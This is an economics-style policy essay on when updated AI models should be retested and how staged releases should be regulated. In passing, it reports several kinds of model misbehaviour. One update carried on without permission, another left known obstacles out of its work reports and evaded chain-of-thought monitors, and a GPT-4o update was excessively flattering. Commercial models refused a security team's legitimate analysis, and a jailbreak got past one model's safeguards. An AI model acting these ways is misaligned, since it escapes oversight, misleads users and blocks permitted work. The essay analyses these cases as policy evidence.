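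Whether the developer stops too early or too late depends on the benefits. Suppose each unit of capability is worth 12 to the developer and nobody else gains. The social payoff, 12*k* − *k*², reaches its maximum of 36 at *k* = 6. With steps of 1, the developer stops too early and the social payoff is 27. With steps of 0.1, it stops far too late and the social payoff is −325.

The regulator could instead scale the allowance to the size of the update, for instance by permitting 12 of extra harm for each unit of extra capability. Steps of 1 and steps of 0.1 would then both end at 6. But a developer could get around this rule with one very large step. A single release that takes the model from 0 to 12 adds harm of 144, or exactly 12 per unit, so it passes with a social payoff of zero. The rule limits only the average harm per unit, so the low harm from the earlier units offsets the much higher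 harm from the later ones.

An absolute limit applies to the harm of the whole model, so with a limit of 36, the developer stops at a capability of 6 whether it gets there in one step or in sixty. The regulator still has to know enough about costs and benefits to choose the limit, as with any pass mark.

### Testing costs and delay

The drawback of an absolute limit is that the developer has to test the whole model before each release, including abilities it did not mean to change. Suppose a full test costs $2 million, and each month's improvements are worth $1 million a month once users have them. If the developer releases every *T* months, testing costs 2/*T* million dollars a month. Improvements wait an average of *T*/2 months, which costs another *T*/2 million dollars a month. The total cost is lowest when the developer releases every two months. If a test cost $8 million, the best interval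 would be four months. A 30-day review before each release would add about $1 million a month, however often the developer released.

Expensive tests therefore push developers back towards fewer, larger releases. Some of the delayed updates may fix safety problems, such as a newly discovered way around the model's safeguards, and delaying them leaves a more dangerous model on the market.

A regulator can avoid much of this cost by combining the absolute limit with a trigger for retesting, measured from the last tested version, provided it leaves a margin below that limit. If the trigger is one unit of capability, a model that passed at *k* = 6 could rise to almost 7 without another test, and its harm would approach 49 instead of 36. To keep harm below 36, the regulator would have to fail any model tested above 5. A smaller trigger needs a smaller margin but more tests.

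### What counts as a new model

Companies have used both numbers and general descriptions to define which changes need a new evaluation. Before its rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new comprehensive assessment when a model passed either of two thresholds, measured from the last model assessed that way. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, and the other was six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

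OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no such number. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and incremental updates that show an unexpectedly large rise in capability. The company can detect such a rise only by doing some testing on every update.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. If a developer changes a model so much that its earlier reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold, the code requires a new full risk assessment before the changed model goes on the market. The code allows a lighter process for models that are about as safe as a reference model, or safer. The reference model must itself have gone through the full process, unless it was already on the market when the code was published. This condition makes it hard for a developer to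 justify each update by its likeness to the previous one.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Computing power used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total that makes a model a frontier model, but the law does not define a substantial modification. Large developers set their own criteria and must explain them in their safety frameworks. The proposed American AI Security Act uses almost the same phrase for the updates that would need a government review.

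### Disputes over updates

Developers and their critics have disagreed about which releases need a full safety report. In April 2025, OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 models, which it said outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted a company spokesperson saying that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get its own system card, the safety report OpenAI usually publishes for a model. A developer that reports only on models it labels "frontier" can improve a less advanced model many times without having to publish a report.

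Google gave the public access to an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card weeks later. Critics, including a group of British members of parliament, accused the company of breaking its international commitments on safety reporting. The central disagreement was whether public access to an experimental model counts as a release.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because there was no agreed test of that ability.

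OpenAI now documents many of its smaller updates. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2, states that the approach to safety is largely the same as for the two previous versions. OpenAI added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 22 September 2026, according to the card's change log. On 7 October it published a separate card for an update to both models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception, among other topics. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a further addendum for Luna on 29 October.

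These documents came out 15 and 22 days apart. If each version had needed a 30-day government review, the next would have been ready before the review ended. A regulator would have to exempt some updates or persuade the company to combine them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's own safety standard can stop an update. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra, but shelved the update in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

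The update, GPT-6.1 Astra, had also improved by being less "lazy", meaning less likely to ease off when a task became difficult. But in tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI said the training incident of 20 September involved a different model.

Citing The Wall Street Journal, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reported that the model had done worse than earlier versions on key measures of safety, and that OpenAI would keep the base model for more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A failed test may therefore end one version without ending development. Repairing a model can be efficient because the developer does not waste the money it spent on training. But the next version may then start from a model that failed,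 so a regulator would want to see the earlier test result.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving its predecessor (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It is unclear from public reports whether OpenAI developed the new model from the base model it had kept.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the previous Astra release. The two performed similarly on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model respects its users' intentions and limits. The new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

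According to the September card, GPT-6 Astra was already harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In two successive comparisons, then, the new model was harder to monitor than a recent predecessor. This pattern may matter less than it seems to, for two reasons. The September findings came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, and in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received only about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

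The total change since GPT-5.6 Sol is still hard to work out from these cards. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because the tests and grading methods change. A developer can make scores comparable by running an old model on the new tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra after updating its alignment tests in September. A regulator could require developers to do the same with the last model that went through a full evaluation.

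Random error makes small declines hard to notice. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests in a test with 1,000 questions, and the next version refuses 94 percent. That one-point difference could easily be chance, since a difference would have to be about two points to be statistically significant. Ten such declines would bring the rate down to 85 percent, yet perhaps none would look significant from one version to the next. Comparing the latest version with the original would show the decline clearly.

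Evaluators may also disagree about how much an update improves a model's capabilities. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own biological tests suggested very little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Another firm, Irregular, found no improvement in cyber capabilities, although thezvi read the overall results as a moderate improvement. The same update could therefore trigger a re-test under one set of tests but not another, so the rule has to specify the tests in advance.

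### Medical devices cleared by likeness

Medical device regulators have decades of experience with products that change gradually. Under a procedure called 510(k), the US Food and Drug Administration clears a device if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device can then serve as a predicate for the next one.

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the predicates of the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy did not have to run a clinical trial before selling the implant. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after data from a British registry showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

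In its guidance, the agency tells manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version it last cleared, so several small changes can together require a new submission. But the agency still clears a device based on its similarity to an earlier one. This resembles the example with an allowance for each update, where the developer tests every step and the total harm keeps growing. A good rule for when to re-test does not prevent this drift if the test has no fixed standard.

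Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 510(k) devices that underwent the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify the predicates of 127 of these devices. Of the 127, 56 (44 percent) had at least one predicate that had also undergone such a recall. The recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely to have such a predicate as a matched group of other devices.

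This association does not prove that the predicates caused the later problems. Some types of device may be riskier than others, although matching should remove part of that difference. Neither study measured how many recalls a full trial of every device would have prevented, or how many patients would have waited longer for a useful device. An implant is also much harder to withdraw than an AI model that runs on a company's own servers, because removing it takes an operation. But a model's abilities can change in many areas at once, so it is harder to judge how similar two models are than how similar two hip implants are.

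### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a derivative of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Boeing therefore did not have to show that every unchanged part met current standards. Under its rules, the agency must also consider earlier relevant changes when it decides whether a new change is significant. In principle, this prevents a manufacturer from splitting a major redesign into minor ones.

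The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given the FAA still contained the smaller figure. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

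An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, recommended in 2019 that regulators assess every change in the context of the whole aircraft. For AI, this would mean testing an updated model together with the tools and permissions it will have when deployed. Otherwise, a developer might test a new model without internet access and separately give an old model internet access, but never test the new model with internet access.

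Boeing also had a financial reason to stay below the threshold for pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. A requirement that applies only to changes above a certain size gives a manufacturer a reason to keep its changes below that size, or at least to describe them as smaller.

The crashes are stronger evidence that regulators need accurate information than that small steps are dangerous. MCAS was dangerous because of its design, and a new type of aircraft could have had the same fault. A full certification might have exposed it, but only if the FAA had known how the final version of the software worked. An AI regulator that relies on a developer's description of an update has the same problem, even if it measures the change from the last tested version.

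### Cooperation in instalments

Small steps can also help. In *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, Pitchford and Snyder (2004) describe an extreme version of the hold-up problem, in which the buyer gets the whole benefit whether it pays or not. A seller that has to invest everything at once therefore invests nothing, but gradual investment nearly reaches the best outcome.

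Now suppose the seller invests in instalments and the buyer repays the cost of each before the next. If the buyer misses a payment, the seller stops for good. So the buyer weighs the money it would save by not paying against the value of the future instalments it would lose. The relationship may also end for outside reasons after any instalment. As the chance of this approaches zero, the parties can get as close as they like to the best possible result.

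In the paper's numerical example, an investment of *k* is worth 2√*k* to the buyer. The best investment is 1, which creates a surplus of 1 after subtracting its cost. Each instalment is followed by a 10 percent chance of a breakdown. The first instalment, 0.20, creates a surplus of 0.70 by itself. After five instalments, total investment is 0.49 and the surplus is 0.91. Allowing for breakdowns, the average surplus is 0.90, compared with zero for a one-time investment.

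Each instalment has to be smaller than the one before, because less remains to be gained from continuing and the threat to stop becomes weaker. The second is only about 0.11. There also can't be an instalment that both sides know is the last. The buyer would not pay for it, so the seller would not make it, and then the buyer would have no reason to pay for the one before. A fixed cost of checking each instalment, such as the cost of a full safety test, destroys the arrangement in a similar way, because it eventually exceeds what is left to gain.

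A regulator that can refuse later updates has a comparable threat. Suppose each update earns a developer 5, after which it is supposed to monitor the model at a cost of *c*, but no rule can enforce the monitoring directly. With a single release, the developer takes the 5 and skips the monitoring. If each update instead has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, later updates are worth an expected 9 × (5 − *c*) to a developer that keeps monitoring. If the regulator refuses all further updates after a lapse, the developer will monitor as long as *c* is at most 4.5. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

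This result runs against the idea that indivisible choices are better for society. Dividing the investment helps because each side can respond to what the other has just done. But in Pitchford and Snyder's model, the seller can lose at most the cost of one instalment, and nobody outside the relationship can be harmed. With AI, each equal step in capability may add more harm than the one before, as in the example with *k*², and refusing the next update does not undo the damage from the last. The threat to refuse further updates is also weak if one release may decide a race, as with voluntary restraint.

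### Learning from steps that can be reversed

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers whether society should delay AI until it understands the harm. Waiting may be sensible if research can reveal the harm without anyone using the technology. But if people learn about the harm mainly through use, delay also postpones the learning, which generally favours faster adoption. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it after discovering a problem.

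Being able to withdraw an update can determine whether releasing it is worthwhile for society. For example, an update might bring society 5 a month for ten months but have a 10 percent chance of also doing harm of 100 a month, which no test can detect beforehand. If nobody can withdraw it, the expected payoff is −5 a month, or −50 in total. If the harm becomes visible after one month and the developer then withdraws the update, society expects to lose 5 in the first month but has a 90 percent chance of gaining 45 over the other nine, for an expected total of 35.5.

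Small updates make this kind of learning easier, because the cause of a problem is easier to find after one change than after twenty. OpenAI learned this way in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It later acknowledged that its usual tests had looked good and that it had no specific test for flattery before release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. It later promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

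Users could see the flattery in their own conversations, and the company could restore the previous version on its servers. If a model with open weights gave covert help to a weapons programme, users might not see it and the developer could not recall the model. In the example, if the harm takes ten months to appear, withdrawing the update avoids none of the loss, and the update's expected payoff is again −50.

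## Release to some users before others

A developer can decide who gets a model as well as when to release it. It can give a few trusted organisations access first, or give everyone access but block some functions. These options matter for the claim about all-or-nothing tests because a model that is too dangerous to release to everyone may still be worth giving to a few vetted users, as in the earlier example.

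### From internal use to open weights

In the narrowest release, only the developer's own staff use the model. The developer can then admit users whose identity and purpose it has checked. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. A developer can also open a model to the public but block certain functions, such as finding flaws in other people's software. With general access, anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, where the developer can still monitor requests and close accounts. In the widest release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

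The company can switch the model off under every option except open weights, but this does not undo harm the model has already done. If a criminal has used it to steal a hospital's records, closing his account won't reverse the theft.

A staged release can also end in an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). The Chinese company Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model to users on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so many people who can download the model still can't run it.

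### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A test of the model's abilities would give the same result for both, although the expected harm may be very different. A pre-release safety test for Fable 5 therefore has to cover the safeguards too, since a user who gets around them has something close to Mythos 5.

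Concern about Fable 5's safeguards seems to have prompted the export control order of 12 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

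Anthropic also said that it, the American government, the British AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. If the company's account is correct, extensive testing before release did not settle whether the model should stay available.

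Although the order covered only foreign nationals, Anthropic cut off all its customers and asked Amazon Web Services to do the same in every region, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. A rule that excludes some users works only if the developer can tell who they are, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no quick way to do so.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial model that millions of people could already use. A suspension benefits society only if it prevents more harm than the developer and users together lose from it. If other public models can do the same damage, suspending one prevents little harm. However, one demonstration does not show the worst a jailbreak could do, and officials may have known more than they told the company. The government could at least reverse its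 decision, as it did on 30 June.

### A head start for defenders

The case for giving some users early access is especially clear in cybersecurity, where the same model helps defenders repair software and attackers break into it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab can release a new model to everyone immediately, give it to the defender alone for a period it chooses before releasing it to everyone, or withhold it from both sides. The defender then races to fix software flaws before the attacker exploits them.

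The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually over about nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The attacker can also wait for the patch and work backwards from it to the flaw. Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the AI model the player has.

The following table gives the average times implied by the paper's success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Mythos Preview. It covers a single flaw and leaves out attacks based on a patch.

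| Models in use | Attacker's exploit is ready after | Defender's patch ships after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but it increases the attacker's lead from 1.5 to 3.1 weeks. If only the defender has the better model, the patch ships 1.5 weeks before the exploit is ready, so the gap between the two sides' capabilities matters more than their overall level.

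In the full game, Landolt and colleagues measure the defender's welfare in units of the damage from one week's attack on an unpatched system. When the attacker and defender both switch from GPT-4o to the much newer Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare rises only from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks become more frequent. If the attacker stays one generation behind, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47.

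The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week it keeps the model from the general public. With two flaws and a penalty of 0.05 a week, the best head start for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. The penalty then totals 1.2, and the defender's welfare improves by 3.48. A longer head start would add more to the penalty than to the defender's welfare.

The success rates are estimates. Landolt and colleagues gave test results to five simulated experts, all versions of the language model GPT-5.1, and asked them for the chance of success at each step. To see how much the experts' disagreement mattered, the researchers drew 150 sets of rates for each of four transitions from one AI model to the next. Early access for the defender was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of draws, depending on the transition.

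These percentages reflect only the differences between the simulated experts, not the probability that early access would work in practice. The simulated experts all use the same language model and may share its errors. All the draws also assume that the defender has the longer route and that an attacker cannot get the new model early.

Whether private and social choices align depends most on the assumption about the lab's payoff. The lab in the game counts every unit of damage to the defender as its own loss, which removes the externality. If it counted only a tenth of the defender's gain, it would gain 0.35 from the 24-week head start and lose 1.2, so it would rather release the model to everyone at once. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a real lab may choose a shorter head start than society would want.

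### Who has to wait

A head start also depends on attackers having no other source of a comparable model. But they may steal the model, train a cheaper copy on its answers, or use a foreign one. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who lack such alternatives, and these may be small companies and volunteer programmers rather than foreign intelligence services.

Suppose vetted defenders take a random time to put protection in place, at an average rate of *μ* per year, and attackers find a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year. If general release follows after *τ* years, the chance that protection comes before both the substitute and the release is

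[*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*)] × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

Under Commey's main assumptions, defenders need about five months on average, and attackers need just over a year to find a substitute. A 24-week head start would then succeed 58 percent of the time, and an unlimited one 72 percent. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, the figures fall to 10 and 11 percent. Lengthening the head start then barely helps, because attackers will probably find a substitute before defenders finish.

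Some evidence suggests that substitutes arrive quickly. According to Commey, the AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well in its cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A head start of 24 weeks, about five and a half months, falls within that range. But test scores do not measure how long a particular group of attackers needs to start using a substitute.

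Restrictions can also hinder defenders. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to use commercial AI models to analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. This single case does not show how often safeguards hinder defenders.

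Commey compares the social payoff of four policies: permanent controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Under the main assumptions, a head start of 1.72 years has the highest payoff, slightly above that of immediate open weights with safeguards. Of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate open weights with safeguards came first in 44 percent, the head start in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and minimal restrictions in 7 percent.

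These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities either. Controlled access wins in 8 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32 percent with wider ones. The model is more useful for identifying what a regulator would need to measure than for choosing a policy. For example, severe misuse by casual attackers favours control, while a large contribution from independent defenders favours openness.

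A developer's own interests may lead it to restrict a model too much or too little. Controlled access protects subscription income and gives the developer data about its users, even if it does nothing for security. A developer that gets these benefits and ignores the defenders it excludes may restrict access more than is best for society. But publishing the weights can also benefit the developer, by attracting other firms to its technology and undercutting a rival's paid product. If the harm from misuse falls on others, the developer may publish weights it should have kept private.

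The quality of the model probably affects which mistake is more likely. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a developer that can choose any degree of openness from 0 to 1. A developer with a weak model often makes it partly open so that another firm will improve it and increase the revenue they share. A developer with a strong model tends to keep it closed because it can already charge for it. The analysis includes no external harm, so a developer may keep a strong model closed without any concern for safety. The same commercial motive would not stop the developer from selling access to dangerous customers.

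### Expected harm by type of access

Another way to choose a form of release is to set a limit on expected harm and find the widest access that stays below it. Anterola and colleagues illustrate this with cyberattacks by people using a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (plausibly $100 billion to $1 trillion), then estimate how much harm the model would add under each form of access.

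| Type of access | Added harm per year, central estimate | With cybercrime at $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

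The reference point is $1 billion, which comes from the legal definition of a catastrophic risk in California and New York. The table's yearly totals for both kinds of public access are far above that amount, while the total for vetted users is below it. The comparison is loose because the laws refer to a single incident rather than a full year.

The result for vetted users depends on numbers that Anterola and colleagues describe as their own assumptions, without citing a source. They assume that vetting reduces harm from low-skilled attackers to 0.1 percent of its level under public access, and harm from the most capable state attackers to 9 percent. If vetting let through a little over three times as much harm, the central estimate would pass $1 billion. Checking these assumptions would require measuring, for example, how often criminals pass identity checks or take over a trusted customer's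 account. Anterola and colleagues say the data are scattered across many sources and some may not be public.

The results for public access have a different weakness. Almost three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords). The same method attributes $49.9 billion a year to a model that cannot complete a full attack on a test network by itself. A $1 billion limit would therefore also have ruled out public access to much weaker models, which suggests either the limit is too low or the estimates are too high.

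The method also leaves out any help the model gives defenders. If better defences prevented 75 percent of the added harm from common crimes, the estimate for public access would fall to $30.7 billion, still well above the limit. The method does not count benefits to users either, so it will always rank internal use first. It can identify access that is too dangerous under a given limit, but not which access is best for society. Anterola and colleagues do not present it as a rule for release decisions.

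### Three rules for the same two models

An invented example shows how the rules for access affect what a developer does. Suppose a developer can serve any share *x* of the people who want its model, starting with the most trustworthy. It gains 12*x*. External harm is *hx*², because each new group of users is riskier than the last. Other people gain nothing. A safer model has *h* = 8 and a riskier one has *h* = 24.

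The social payoff from releasing a model to a share *x* of users, 12*x* − *hx*², is highest when *x* = 6/*h*. A planner would therefore give the safer model to 75 percent of users and the riskier one to 25 percent. Without a rule, the developer gives both models to everyone.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, a perfect gate passes a model only if full release is better for society than no release. It passes the safer model, which is worth 12 − 8 = 4 to society, and blocks the riskier one, which would leave society worse off by 12.

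A staged rule requires a model to pass the safety test before general access but allows a limited preview before it passes. Suppose the rule counts access for up to 80 percent of users as a preview. The developer of the riskier model then opens a preview to exactly 80 percent. The developer gains 9.6 and other people suffer harm of 15.36, so society loses 5.76. If the regulator instead limits previews to 25 percent of users, society gains 1.5.

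Under a priced rule, the developer can choose any level of access but must pay a charge equal to the expected harm. This makes its payoff the same as society's, so it chooses the level of access that the planner would.

| Rule | Access to safer model | Social payoff | Access to riskier model | Social payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 | 100% | −12 |
| All-or-nothing gate | 100% | 4 | None | 0 |
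| Gate, with previews of up to 80% | 100% | 4 | 80% | −5.76 |
| Gate, with previews of up to 25% | 100% | 4 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Charge equal to expected harm | 75% | 4.5 | 25% | 1.5 |

More options never make a well-informed planner worse off, because the planner can ignore them, but a developer that doesn't pay for harm will use an extra option whenever it is profitable. In the example, a preview for more than 50 percent of users leaves society worse off than banning the riskier model completely. The two-stage approval process of Guerreiro and colleagues avoids this problem because the regulator, not the developer, sets the size of the test group.

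The developer stops at exactly 80 percent because the rule sets its threshold there. Qiu and colleagues find similar behaviour when they model a regulator that exempts an AI system from a penalty if it is open enough. Depending on the penalty, the developer's best choice can be the exact degree of openness that earns the exemption. A rule for staged access therefore needs to define a preview carefully, including whether customers may pass the model on to their own users.

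The comparison changes if the regulator misjudges harm. Suppose it believes *h* is 10 for the riskier model when *h* is really 24. The model would pass the gate, and society would lose 12. With a charge based on the same mistake, the developer would serve 60 percent of users, and society would lose only 1.44. The loss is smaller because the charge still discourages the developer from serving the riskiest users. As with liability, the charge works only if the developer can pay.

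A preview could reveal the mistake before general access. At 25 percent access, the regulator would expect harm of about 0.6 but see 1.5. This works only if the harm appears during the preview and the regulator can use it to predict what other users would do. Developers choose vetted users because they are unlikely to misuse the model, so a preview without incidents may show that the model works reliably for honest customers but reveal little about what criminals would do with it.

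### Adopting a technology gradually

Access can also differ by use. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will not be able to switch back.

Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. A planner therefore starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds others as confidence grows. A sector should switch once its immediate gain is larger than the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster.

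This example applies the paper's condition to invented figures. The new technology produces 110 a year, compared with 100 for the old one. Its output grows by 3 percent a year, compared with 1 percent for the old one, and society discounts the future at 5 percent. The new technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case the disaster arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year. When it arrives, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back.

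A sector should wait a little under four years before adopting the technology if the damage after a disaster would equal its whole output, and about eight years if the damage would be one and a half times its output. In either sector, a firm that bore only a tenth of the damage would adopt immediately, because even after a disaster it would soon earn more with the new technology than with the old one.

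Faster progress can be a reason to wait longer. If the new technology grew by 4 percent a year instead of 3, the more dangerous sector should wait about nine years instead of eight. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a fast-growing technology does much more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes future output more important relative to present output, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

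Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes can produce the best pattern of adoption if the rates differ by sector. A rule that treats all sectors alike can help but is generally not enough. A single release test for an AI model has this limitation because it allows either every use or none. If the regulator cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they suggest prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough. For AI, a regulator might allow a model in office software but not in power stations, if someone can check where customers use it.

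The case for waiting depends on how people learn about the technology's danger. In this model, they learn at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. If they learn mainly through use, a possibility Gans considers, waiting helps less. Early access for a small group can provide some experience, but only of the kinds of use the developer allows.
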